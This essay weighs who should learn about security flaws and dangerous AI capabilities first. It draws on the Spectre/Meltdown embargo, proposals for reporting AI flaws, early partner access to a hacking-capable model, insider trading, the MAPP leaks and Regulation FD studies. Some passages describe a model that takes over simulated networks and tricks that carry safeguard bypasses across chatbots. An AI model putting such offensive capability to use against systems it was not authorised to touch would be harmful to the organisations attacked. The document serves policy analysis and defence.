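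Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them in advance. In 2017 several groups of researchers, including Jann Horn of Project Zero, found that running instructions early leaves traces in the chip's fast memory. A malicious program could use these traces to work out passwords and other secrets from other programs on the same machine. The flaws, which the researchers called Spectre and Meltdown, affected most of the world's computers. Cloud services were particularly at risk because strangers share their machines.

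Horn's group reported the flaws to the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Others found out over the next seven months.

| Date | Who learned | Lead over the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm | 216 days |
| By 11 June | Companies that design their own chips on Arm's architecture | At least 206 days |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team | About 170 days |
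| Exact dates not publicly known | Large Intel customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba | Not publicly known |
| End of November | Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system | About five weeks |
| Late December | The security team of FreeBSD, a free operating system | Two weeks at most |
| 3 January 2018 | The public, CERT/CC and US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team | None |

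Google started late by accident, because the chip companies assumed that Horn had told his colleagues, but Project Zero had kept the secret from the rest of Google, according to TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018). Nobody brought web browsers into the work until late October, when Microsoft showed that an attack through a browser was possible. The chip companies hardly spoke to one another until a meeting in early November. The work went much better after that, and a Google engineer even explained one of his fixes to Microsoft.

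SecurityWeek reported that Project Zero set the embargo date after consulting the companies. It extended its usual 90 days to 222 days, ending on 9 January 2018, because the fixes were complicated. The chip companies decided whom to tell in the meantime.

The secret came out six days early. Linux developers work in public, and one observer noticed that a change to the core of the system looked like a security fix rushed to meet a deadline (Willison (2018)). Speculation spread, The Register published a story, and Google released the details on 3 January. By then, thousands of people had been working on the problem, and Microsoft's head of security response was amazed that it had stayed secret for so long.

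FreeBSD could not estimate when its fixes would be ready, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, told customers that Intel's embargo had kept it from understanding how badly they might be affected. Some fixes also caused harm. An early Meltdown update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer, and another Windows update stopped some machines with AMD chips from starting. Manion blames these flaws on the difficulty of the problem and, in some cases, a lack of time.

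The US government was the most controversial omission. At the Senate hearing in July 2018, the committee's chairman said that only IBM had reported contacting the government before 3 January (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018)). Senators were especially unhappy that Chinese companies had been told first, because China's government might have learned of the flaws from them. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* reported that security researchers knew of no evidence of misuse. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's equipment suppliers to notify the Department of Homeland Security promptly (Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018)).

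In a letter to Congress, Intel (2018) defended its decision to tell only companies that could help protect users, and its plan to brief governments shortly before 9 January. It argued that most industrial control systems were at low risk, and that warning their operators would have made a leak more likely without producing fixes any sooner.

This is close to the purpose test, and Intel was right that a power company could not have written the fix. But reducing harm also includes preparing people to install it. Manion argues that US-CERT and similar bodies needed some warning to give accurate advice on the first day, and that surprise made organisations waste effort on Spectre and Meltdown when they had more urgent problems. A short notice giving the date and likely severity, without the technical details, would have been enough.

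Microsoft has a programme that warns qualifying governments five days before it publishes a flaw, but that would have been too late in this case, because the secret came out six days ahead of schedule.

Telling Alibaba early was easier to defend than it sounded, because Alibaba runs one of the world's largest cloud services and had the same reason to hear early as Amazon did. The senators worried about what China's government might do with the information, which is a separate question from whether Alibaba had work to do. A stronger objection is that FreeBSD and DigitalOcean had much the same work to do and heard far later, or not at all.

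Manion still judged the process reasonably successful, because the major companies cooperated and protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had worried too much about leaks and should have told more people. Arm apparently came to agree. When researchers found another variant in 2018, Arm briefed the Department of Homeland Security before the public announcement (Kim, 2018, *Testimony of Joyce Kim*).

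### Proposals for AI

Several researchers have proposed similar systems for AI. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, for example, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) want developers to report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. They expect this to help other developers manage risks and policymakers write better-targeted rules. Under the purpose test, these benefits justify telling the two groups at different times. A developer about to release a model that shares a reported weakness needs to know immediately, but policymakers can usually wait.

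*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the practice in computer security. It concerns AI capabilities that people could use for either protection or harm, such as finding software flaws. Whoever discovers one would report it to a central coordinator, which would pass the important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. Developers therefore wouldn't need to know who all the relevant defenders are. But the proposal depends heavily on the coordinator's judgement and on developers reporting discoveries that might delay their own products.

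Voluntary promises to report are often loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gave one developer half marks for information sharing because the developer only "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients don't share reports with other affected groups by default. This matters because a trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others. The finder has to contact each developer separately, using forms with 7 to 53 fields. After consulting 49 experts, the researchers built a system that can send one report to several developers and coordinators, though the recipients still have to act on it.

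Charnock and colleagues propose instead that developers publish summaries of how they use their most capable models internally and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Some facts, such as which family a model belongs to, could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. This approach fits the idea of giving each recipient only what it needs, and it still gives the public some information.

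### Who chooses the defenders

One objection to all of these systems is that whoever holds the information decides who gets protected. Intel told big customers before small ones, and Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners. A company will naturally think first of organisations it already knows and sells to. An American developer may overlook a foreign government's cybersecurity agency, even if that agency protects millions of people.

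The objection is correct, but telling everyone at once would not remove the unfairness. If Horn had published in June 2017, FreeBSD, Microsoft and every attacker would have heard at the same time. Microsoft has far more engineers and would probably have finished its fixes first. Users of small systems would have been exposed for longer than they were.

A better answer is to make the choice less arbitrary. Google's Matt Linton said his team uses objective criteria, which for Spectre and Meltdown covered chip designers and operating system maintainers, among others. The FreeBSD project maintains an operating system but did not hear until late December, so someone outside the company needs to check that the company follows its criteria.

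*Asymmetry by Design* suggests ranking defenders by how much depends on them and how safely they can use a powerful model. Large software and cloud companies score highly on both. To avoid simply rewarding size, the report gives equal priority to critical organisations with few experts, such as many energy and water companies, and recommends extra support for them. This matters because some of its other criteria, including market share and existing AI expertise, favour companies that are probably already the developer's customers.

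An independent coordinator could also choose who is told first. CERT/CC usually tells a wider range of organisations than the chip companies did, and accepts a somewhat higher risk of leaks. Manion doubts that a single global coordinator could handle every case, and prefers a network of them. Companies may not trust a coordinator that belongs to a government, since governments are both their customers and their regulators. Government involvement does not guarantee accountability either. US officials now approve the early partners for some AI models, but they do not publish the names or the reasons.

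Anthropic publishes a hash of each software flaw it plans to report. The hash is a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents, but when the details come out later, anyone can check that they match. A developer could do the same with its list of early recipients and its reasons for choosing them, which would at least make it harder to change the record later without outsiders noticing. A matching hash shows that the record hasn't changed since the hash was published, but not that the record was honest or complete.

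### Capabilities that nobody can patch

Coordinated disclosure works because a software flaw usually has a fix. The embargo protects users while the company writes the fix, and has little purpose once they have installed it. Some AI flaws can be fixed too. If a tester finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards, the developer can change the version on its own servers for every user at once, though it can't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

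Software updates blocked some Spectre and Meltdown attacks and slowed computers down, but Manion told the Senate that fully fixing most of the flaws would require newly designed chips. The companies could not reasonably keep the flaws secret until everyone had bought a new computer, so they published once the partial fixes were nearly ready.

A model's ability to break into computers is an even harder case. Defenders can fix the flaws that today's model finds, but a better model may find others. The developer can restrict its own model, but not its competitors'. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Early access therefore gives defenders time, but there is no final fix after which it can end. The developer needs to choose another end point, such as a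 fixed date or the release of a comparable model by someone else.

Publishing the details of Spectre would have shown attackers how to use it, but announcing that Mythos was good at finding software flaws did not give anyone access to the model. So the purpose test often justifies letting defenders use a model early, but it seldom justifies hiding the model's existence from everyone else. The few weeks between Anthropic's warning to US officials about Mythos and its public announcement seem a reasonable time to confirm the results and recruit partners, but a few months would have needed a better explanation.

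Secrecy about details can matter more in biology, where defenders may need years and some of a model's test results might never be safe to publish. A vaccine, for example, would take much longer than 90 days. If a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, the most useful groups to tell first might be public health agencies and the companies that make DNA to order, which could screen orders for it. The developer could still tell the public that the model has this ability, which safeguards it has added and which kinds of organisation it has warned.

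## Risks of telling governments and partners first, and how to limit them

People who are told early for a good reason can still use the information for something else. A bank given early access to a model to look for flaws in its own systems may also learn when the model will launch. Its staff could trade on the date, reveal it by accident or pass it to a government. An official could use early access to make a decision that nobody outside can check. Governments and software companies faced these problems long before frontier AI, and they have tried most of the obvious remedies.

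### Private gain

Until 2017, British ministers and selected officials could see Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures, such as inflation and unemployment, up to 24 hours before publication so that they could prepare a response. The pound trades almost around the clock, so anyone with early access had up to a day to trade on the figures or pass them on.

In early 2017 the finance researcher Alexander Kurov analysed trading in the pound for the *Wall Street Journal* and found that the price tended to move in the right direction before the figures came out. In an earlier study of 21 US announcements that move markets, Kurov and three colleagues found early price moves before seven of them. These moves began about 30 minutes before the announcement and accounted for about half of the total price change. Early price moves don't prove that there was a leak, because some traders collect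 their own data, for example by tracking thousands of online prices to predict inflation, and a very good forecast looks the same as a leak in price records.

The head of the ONS, John Pullinger, ended early access to its figures from 1 July 2017 because he concluded that the damage to public trust outweighed the benefit. He did not have to show that anyone had traded on the figures. His decision also allowed a better test for leaks, because officials lost their early access while private forecasters carried on as before. In *Drift Begone!*, Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe compared trading before and after the change and found that the price drift before releases disappeared. A leak is therefore the most likely explanation for the earlier drift, though the study could not identify who leaked or who traded.

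Ending ministers' early access was a good remedy because they hardly needed it. They can read the inflation figure when everyone else does and comment an hour later. A safety institute needs early access to test a model before launch, so any safeguards need to preserve that access.

The SEC once gave some investors a head start by accident. Companies file reports through its EDGAR system, and data firms could pay for a direct feed. *Run EDGAR Run* (Rogers, Skinner and Zechman, 2017) compared the times when reports of insiders' share trades reached subscribers and when they appeared on the SEC's public website. Subscribers got most of the reports first, usually by seconds, and prices and trading volumes began to respond before the public could see them. The subscribers had broken no rule. The SEC had not checked that its two channels delivered at the same time, and it promised to fix the system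 after the early findings became public. An AI developer could also give some people an accidental head start if a partner's software lists a new model an hour before the announcement.

The US STOCK Act of 2012 bans members of Congress and their staff from using nonpublic information from their work for personal benefit, and similar provisions cover executive branch officials. The act states that they owe a duty of trust to the government and the public, which matters because insider trading law usually requires a breach of duty. Members must also report trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days.

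In January 2020 senators attended a closed briefing on the coronavirus, and several of them or their families traded shares before the market began to crash on 20 February. Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.72 million on 13 February. He said he had relied on public news, and the Justice Department investigated but charged nobody.

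By mid-February the virus was widely reported, so prosecutors would have had to show that Burr knew something that wasn't public and that he sold because of it. A tester who sells shares in a software company after seeing a powerful new model would have a similar defence, since many people publicly predict that AI will hurt software companies.

A ban on trading is easier to enforce, because nobody has to prove why the person traded. An institute could forbid staff who test unreleased models to buy or sell shares in AI developers, chipmakers and software companies until the model is public. Forbidding staff to own such shares would be stricter, but many of the best testers used to work for AI developers and still hold shares in them. The STOCK Act does not cover a partner's engineers, so the developer has to put any ban, including one on shadow trading, in its contract with the partner.

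Insider betting is harder to police than insider share trading. Prediction markets are trying to curb it, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). One of them, Kalshi, now asks for employment details before it accepts some bets. Washenko's *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets* (2026) called this a minor hurdle for people willing to cheat. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) reported that in October Kalshi was looking into a handful of small winning bets on the next White House press secretary. A winning long shot proves little by itself, because if people back 50 different outcomes that each have a 2% chance, one will win on average. An investigator could learn much more by comparing the winners with a list of people who knew the answer, so developers have good reason to keep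 such a list for every unreleased model.

Early access can also benefit partners at other people's expense, even if the partners make no trades. Independent researchers earn bounties by finding flaws in big companies' software, and they had no access to Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic gave it to its Glasswing partners. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tracked these researchers through public records of who found each flaw. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. The head start shifted their work rather than ending it, which seems an acceptable tradeoff for partners finding their own flaws.

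### Leaks

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes. The companies sign confidentiality agreements and use the advance notice to write protections for their own customers.

In July 2025 hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft linked some of the attacks to Chinese state hackers. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May and reported them to Microsoft. The company told MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and released fixes on 8 July. It later traced the first attempted attacks to 7 July. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was examining whether a MAPP member had leaked the details.

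The dates are suspicious but not conclusive. The hackers may have found the flaws themselves, or learned of them from someone who knew about the contest entry. The larger wave of attacks later in July is weak evidence of a leak, because the first fixes were incomplete and anyone could study them to find a way around them. Only the attacks before 8 July require the hackers to have known about the flaws early.

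Microsoft confirmed changes to the programme that August but would not say what the inquiry had found. Companies in countries that make them report flaws to the government, including China, now receive a general written description at the same time as the fix, instead of sample attack code. Microsoft restricted this whole group of members without publicly showing that any of them was responsible. The precaution was reasonable, but probably unfair to members that had kept the secret.

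Microsoft had already expelled one member, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 for breaking its secrecy agreement, after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online. The researcher who had discovered the flaw recognised his own data in the code, which suggested that the leak came from the small group that had received the data. A developer can make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different document, but this won't help if someone leaks an idea, such as which part of SharePoint to look at. Secrecy agreements have a similar weakness, because the developer can't enforce one until it knows who talked.

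AI developers have some advantages over Microsoft. Partners normally use an unreleased model on the developer's own servers, so the developer can log every request and cut off an account with unusual activity. But the logs won't show an engineer telling a friend what the model can do, and they won't help stop an intruder unless someone reads them. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on its launch day.

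The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and 87% with 200. The 1% is illustrative, and a large bank is presumably more careful than a small start-up. But a developer that expands a programme from a dozen organisations to 200 should assume the secret will come out.

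Wider access may still be worth the risk. Mosk compared the first Glasswing partners with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude, and found that the partners more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to large companies outside China. The share of the partners' flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese companies, from a baseline of 1.4%.

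The fall in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited is limited evidence, because the share can fall while the number exploited stays the same. Suppose a company discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them. If it then discloses 1,500 more that no attacker exploits, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.56%. The number of exploited flaws, which stayed steady, is better evidence, and it suggests that the programme did not noticeably help attackers. It is weaker evidence that the programme prevented attacks, and the data do not show whether users installed the fixes. Anthropic also chose the partners, so they may have differed from other companies in ways the comparison does not account for.

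### Use for another purpose

Spies can use the same software flaws that defenders need to fix. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. Few companies can write and distribute a fix that quickly, so the ministry often learns of flaws before they are fixed. The rules also forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

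In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs, and told the volunteers who maintain it, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

Two main pieces of evidence suggest that Chinese intelligence uses the reports. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including one connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and thought the new rules were a likely reason.

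The study shows who can probably see the reports, but not what they do with them. The rise in attacks could also have come from more skilled hackers, or from Microsoft getting better at detecting attacks. Neither source traced a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Intelligence agencies probably use some of the reports, since it would be odd to ignore such a convenient supply, but there is no good public estimate of how many.

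The 48-hour rule also fits the SharePoint case imperfectly, because it requires companies to report only flaws in their own products. The rules merely encourage people to report flaws in other companies' products. A Chinese security firm that learned of a SharePoint flaw through MAPP may not have had to tell the ministry, though it might have found a request hard to refuse.

The US government has a similar conflict of interest. The National Security Agency (NSA) kept a Windows flaw secret for years and built a hacking tool around it. It warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The NSA had said in 2015 that it disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show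 how dangerous the other 9% were, though vendors had already fixed some of them.

Since June 2026 the NSA has also had a leading role in measuring how well new AI models can hack. A developer that gives the NSA a model should expect the agency to notice offensive uses, whatever the purpose of the test.

Developers can sign an agreement that limits what a government may use its early access for, or ask an agency to keep its testers apart from its hackers. Both are worth trying, but a government can change its internal rules, and the developer would rarely find out. Limiting what the agency receives is more dependable. A safety institute needs to run the model to judge how good it is at finding flaws, but it does not need a list of the unfixed flaws the model has already found in other people's software.

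Excluding whole countries is cruder, and it leaves some ordinary users less safe. Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, seven months before Glasswing, so Huawei and Lenovo could not get Mythos Preview. According to Mosk, each partner disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than it would have if it had followed the Chinese companies' trend. People all over the world use Lenovo laptops, and they did not choose Anthropic's policy. The exclusion may still be right, given what the Chinese state could do with the model.

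### Decisions that outsiders cannot check

Suppose a government centre tests an unreleased model on a simulated company network, and the model takes over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. The developer adds a filter, officials are satisfied, and the model launches in July. The public sees only the launch, and would have seen the same thing if the test had gone well, if officials had ignored a bad result under political pressure, or if they had never run the test.

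Private reporting has clearly helped officials by telling them things they would not otherwise know. But outsiders can't correct the officials' mistakes, because they don't know what information the officials had at the time. If something goes wrong a year later, the developer can point to a government review that the government can say it isn't allowed to discuss.

The 3 in 10 figure is a real result that the UK AI Security Institute published for Mythos Preview. According to Mosk's summary, the model completed an average of 22 of the test's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody was defending the network. With these details, outsiders can argue about whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model. For example, a sceptic can point out that real companies have people who notice an attack.

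By contrast, the Trump administration told the American centre to stop publishing on what leading models can do, according to June reports described in Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The centre has since changed its name from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November it still had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

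Both could be true. More money would probably improve the tests, but only publication would show whether someone had changed the results.

There is a good case for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help others repeat the attack. Test questions become useless once developers can train on them. Thieves could use a published list of everyone with access to a dangerous model to choose their targets. Charnock and colleagues add that developers may be more open with outside reviewers who promise confidentiality, especially if the review is likely to find weak internal processes. A centre that published everything might therefore learn less from developers.

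These arguments justify withholding attack methods, test questions and some names, but not the rules for a decision or the fact that someone made one. Bot Mutiny reports that in the lawsuit over the White House's unpublished framework, the government withheld 60 pages of records and found no part it could release separately. The framework may contain secret thresholds for hacking ability, but it probably also contains some information that would be safe to publish, such as who makes the final decision.

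Secret rules also give an advantage to whoever has read them. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had seen the framework were the big ones, and that open-source developers were mostly left out. A small company can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know what the review involves. Allen makes the more serious charge that the administration has a record of retaliating against AI companies that refuse some uses of their technology. His group is suing the government, so it has a reason to stress this, but under any president, officials who can keep their reasons for delaying a product secret could delay it for bad reasons.

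*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of decisions about frontier systems in which officials could classify the content of an entry but not its existence. Freedom of information lawsuits already produce similar lists, such as the index of withheld records in the framework case, but a permanent register would give outsiders this information without a lawsuit. It would show, for instance, that officials had approved 28 requests and refused none, but not whether they should have refused some. Someone with access to the classified content, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general, would have to judge that, and should not report to the officials who made the decisions.

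Some companies already plan to tell governments more than they tell the public. The Abu Dhabi company G42 promises to publish a non-sensitive version of its safety framework and to give the UAE government more detail, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. This is better than publishing nothing, but readers cannot tell whether the public version omits only technical detail or also bad news.

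### What safety institutes say they use

The British and American institutes say more about how they publish results than about how they control their own staff.

| Safeguard | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy agreements | Says it protects developers' sensitive information; full terms not public | Has agreements with developers; full terms not public |
| Trading bans | General civil service and market abuse rules; any stricter ban for testers not publicly known | STOCK Act and federal conflict-of-interest law; any stricter ban for testers not publicly known |
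| List of people with access | Not public | Not public |
| Access logs | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Later publication | Publishes selected results | Published some results, then stopped in 2026 |

The UK institute said in 2024 that it keeps its methods confidential so that developers can't manipulate the tests, and that it leaves commercial secrets and national security details out of its published results. That is sensible, but the institute decides what to leave out, and it depends on developers' goodwill for access to their next models.

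Britain has also addressed the risk of private gain by those in charge. When the investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the institute's forerunner in 2023, the government said he would give up personal holdings in companies building the most general AI models. A chair's investments are easy to find, and overlooking them would be embarrassing. Reporters are much less likely to ask what shares a junior tester owns, though the tester may know more about a particular model.

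The institutes could publish how many people had access to each model and what trading rules applied to them, and have an outside auditor check the logs. They don't need to publish the testers' names, and doing so could make the testers targets for spies. Developers could ask their commercial partners to do the same. Anthropic named 11 outside organisations when it launched Glasswing, but not the more than 40 others that got access at the same time or the roughly 150 that joined in June. Mosk also found that the launch partners were already using the model in March, so their lead over the public was longer than the 63 days counted from the April announcement.

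## What Regulation FD did to companies and investors

Brokerage firms warned in 2000 that companies would say less if they had to tell everyone at once. Later research suggests they were mostly wrong about large companies and partly right about small ones. Analysts lost much of their private information at first, but seem to have regained some of it once companies stopped expecting the SEC to enforce the rule.

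Researchers usually can't hear what a finance director tells an analyst, so they look for its effects on share prices, trades and forecasts. Most compare the period before October 2000 with the period after, which is a weak method because so much else was changing.

### Whether companies said less

Many analysts thought companies did say less after Regulation FD. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, in *Stock Return Volatility Before and After Regulation FD*, cite two surveys from 2001 in which 72% and 56% of the analysts who replied said the quality of companies' information had declined. Analysts were not neutral judges, though, because they had just lost their privileged access to that information.

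The researchers tested the complaint with price data from 2,340 companies, comparing the last quarters of 1999 and 2000. Critics had predicted that share prices would jump on a few days if companies saved up their news for occasional announcements, and that prices would overshoot and then reverse if investors had less information and traded on guesses.

Share prices became about 12% more volatile after Regulation FD, adjusting for movements in the whole market. But extreme days accounted for less of the movement, and there was little sign that reversals became more common. Prices moved more when companies published early news about their earnings and less when the regular results came out, and these changes roughly cancelled out. Most of the extra volatility came on days with no earnings news, so the regulation probably didn't cause it.

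A separate study by Heflin and colleagues found that companies published more early earnings news and that analysts' forecasts were as accurate as before. Both studies appeared soon after the rule took effect, so they could not detect slower changes, such as analysts dropping coverage of some companies.

*Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information* (Bailey, Li and colleagues, 2003) also found that companies published more, but only about the current quarter's earnings. Analysts disagreed more in their forecasts and seemed to find it harder to forecast beyond that quarter. This makes sense, because publishing a forecast for two years ahead is riskier than publishing a figure for a quarter that is almost over. Shareholders may sue if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

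More disagreement among analysts is not necessarily bad. If ten analysts get the same hint from the same finance director, their forecasts will agree but reflect only one opinion. The accounting researcher Shyam Sunder, who studied analysts before and after the rule, thought it had made their analysis better and more diverse. In Caley's *Savvy Financial Analysts Have Adapted to Regulation Fair Disclosure*, Sunder says analysts who relied on companies for information could become those companies' marketing tools. This was the SEC's second worry in 2000, and it is a reason not to treat the earlier agreement among analysts as a sign of quality.

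### The downturn and decimal prices

A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of Regulation FD from those of other events around the same time. Technology shares were already falling when the rule took effect, the US was in recession from March to November 2001, and Enron collapsed at the end of that year. Lee, Strong and Zhu (2014), in *Did Regulation Fair Disclosure, Sox, and Other Analyst Regulations Reduce Security Mispricing?*, point out that several other rules on financial reporting and analysts arrived between 2000 and 2003.

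The downturn can also distort measures of forecast accuracy. Suppose analysts misjudge a company's earnings by 10 cents a share both before and after the rule. If the share price falls from $20 to $10 in between, the error doubles from 0.5% to 1% of the price, although the forecasts are no worse. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira ran into this problem in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (2004). When they divided forecast errors by share prices, forecasts seemed to get worse for companies of every size. When they divided instead by the book value of the companies' equity, which doesn't automatically fall with the market, forecasts got worse only for small companies and improved for large ones.

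They also found that share prices moved more around earnings announcements after the rule. But three quarters of the estimated effect disappeared once they controlled for the VIX, an index of the market volatility that investors expect.

The change to decimal prices, by contrast, lowered measured volatility. American exchanges used to price shares in fractions of a dollar, usually sixteenths. Suppose buyers offer $10 for a share and sellers ask $10.0625. Each time a trade at the buyers' price follows one at the sellers' price, the share seems to lose 0.6% of its value, even though nobody has learned anything new. Once prices are in cents, the gap can shrink to one cent and the apparent loss to 0.1%.

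The New York Stock Exchange finished switching to decimal prices on 29 January 2001, three months after Regulation FD took effect, and Nasdaq followed in April. Several early studies found smaller price movements around earnings announcements after the rule, but Bailey and colleagues found no significant change after allowing for the switch to decimal prices.

A finding of "no change" could therefore mean that the rule had no effect on volatility, or that it reduced volatility but the downturn hid the reduction. The best studies use a comparison group that went through the same downturn and the same price change but had less reason to respond to Regulation FD.

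### What analysts lost

If companies stop giving analysts private information, analysts' reports should contain less news and move share prices less. Andreas Gintschel and Stanimir Markov tested this in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (2004). They measured price movements from five days before each forecast or recommendation to one day after it, and left out reports that closely followed a company's own announcement. The average effect of analysts' reports on prices fell by 28% after the rule.

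The SEC wanted that decline, but it has other possible explanations. Investors who had lost money on shares that analysts recommended during the technology boom had good reason to pay less attention to analysts.

*Sell-Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2010) identified analysts who had gone to the same university as a senior manager of a company they covered. Before Regulation FD, shares that these analysts recommended buying outperformed those recommended by analysts without such a tie by 9.36% a year. Afterwards the difference was close to zero. In the UK, which did not change its rules on selective disclosure at the time, analysts with school ties kept their advantage throughout.

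A general loss of faith in analysts would not explain this result, because it should have affected both groups. But the study can't show what the old classmates said to each other, and some of the advantage may have come from knowing a manager's character, which Regulation FD doesn't prevent.

*Is news really news?* measures how closely individual shares in the US and the EU follow the general market on days with and without company news. They should follow it less closely on news days, but for years economists found almost no difference. The difference grew about fivefold when rules against selective disclosure arrived, in the US with Regulation FD and in the EU in 2005. Trading on days without news also fell. This fits the idea that less information was reaching the market privately between announcements. The 2001 recession in the US can't explain the change in the EU four years later.

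It is less clear whether ordinary investors benefited. Dealers charge more to trade a share when they fear the person on the other side knows something they don't. Eleswarapu, Thompson and Venkataraman (2004), in *The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure*, found that this extra charge fell after the rule, as the SEC had hoped. Gomes and colleagues mention another early study that found the opposite.

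### What happened after the SEC lost in court

The SEC's defeat in *Siebel* in September 2005 gave researchers a second chance to test the rule's effects. The text of Regulation FD stayed the same, but companies had less reason to fear it. If the rule had caused the earlier fall in private disclosure, some of that disclosure should have returned.

Ali, Durney and colleagues (2019), in *Managers’ Private Communications with Analysts*, applied Gintschel and Markov's approach to 3,065 shares from a year before the ruling to a year after it. After the ruling, analysts' reports moved prices by an extra 0.09 percentage points a day. That increase is about 12% of the 0.76 points by which companies' own announcements moved prices.

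The increase was larger when an analyst's report mentioned a recent meeting with managers. Foreign companies exempt from Regulation FD showed no significant increase. The effect lasted about four years and faded after the SEC began bringing cases again in 2009, which makes a coincidence less likely. The researchers also surveyed and interviewed securities lawyers, who thought the ruling had made managers less worried about what they said in private.

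*Siebel* left managers free to give their general impressions in private, so the study doesn't show that companies were breaking the law. Some of what analysts gained may have come from lawful conversations that companies had previously been too nervous to have.

In *Did the Siebel Systems Case Limit the SEC's Ability to Enforce Regulation Fair Disclosure?*, Allee, Bushee and colleagues (2022) looked at investors instead of analysts. They checked whether institutions that trade frequently sold unusually many shares in the quarter before a company's earnings dropped sharply.

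| Period | Unusual selling before a large fall in earnings? |
|---|---|
| 1995–1999, before Regulation FD | Yes |
| 2001–2004, after Regulation FD | No |
| Late 2005–2009, after *Siebel* | Yes |

The last period includes the financial crisis, when earnings collapsed at many companies and funds had many other reasons to sell. The researchers therefore separated companies that had kept their conference calls closed before 2000 from those that had opened them. According to Allee's (2019) summary of the study, the selling returned only at companies that had held closed calls, even though companies with open calls went through the same crisis.

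Before Regulation FD, both large and small shareholders among these institutions had sold early, but after *Siebel* only the large ones did. A manager who takes the legal risk of talking privately will presumably do so for the most important shareholders first, so a rule that only partly deters companies may leave an even smaller group with an advantage.

These results matter again because SEC enforcement against public companies fell sharply in the 2025 fiscal year and penalties are getting smaller, according to Morgan Lewis' *Current Developments in SEC Enforcement for Public Companies* (2026). The law firm expects enforcement to rebound in certain areas. If selective disclosure isn't one of them, and companies react as they did after 2005, private hints will probably become more common.

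### What investors still learn in private meetings

Regulation FD allows private meetings, and nearly all listed companies hold them. Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, an investor may combine immaterial details from a meeting with other research to reach a valuable conclusion. For example, a manager might mention that a factory is hiring for a night shift. This would mean little to most people, but it would be very useful to an investor who already suspects that a new product is selling well.

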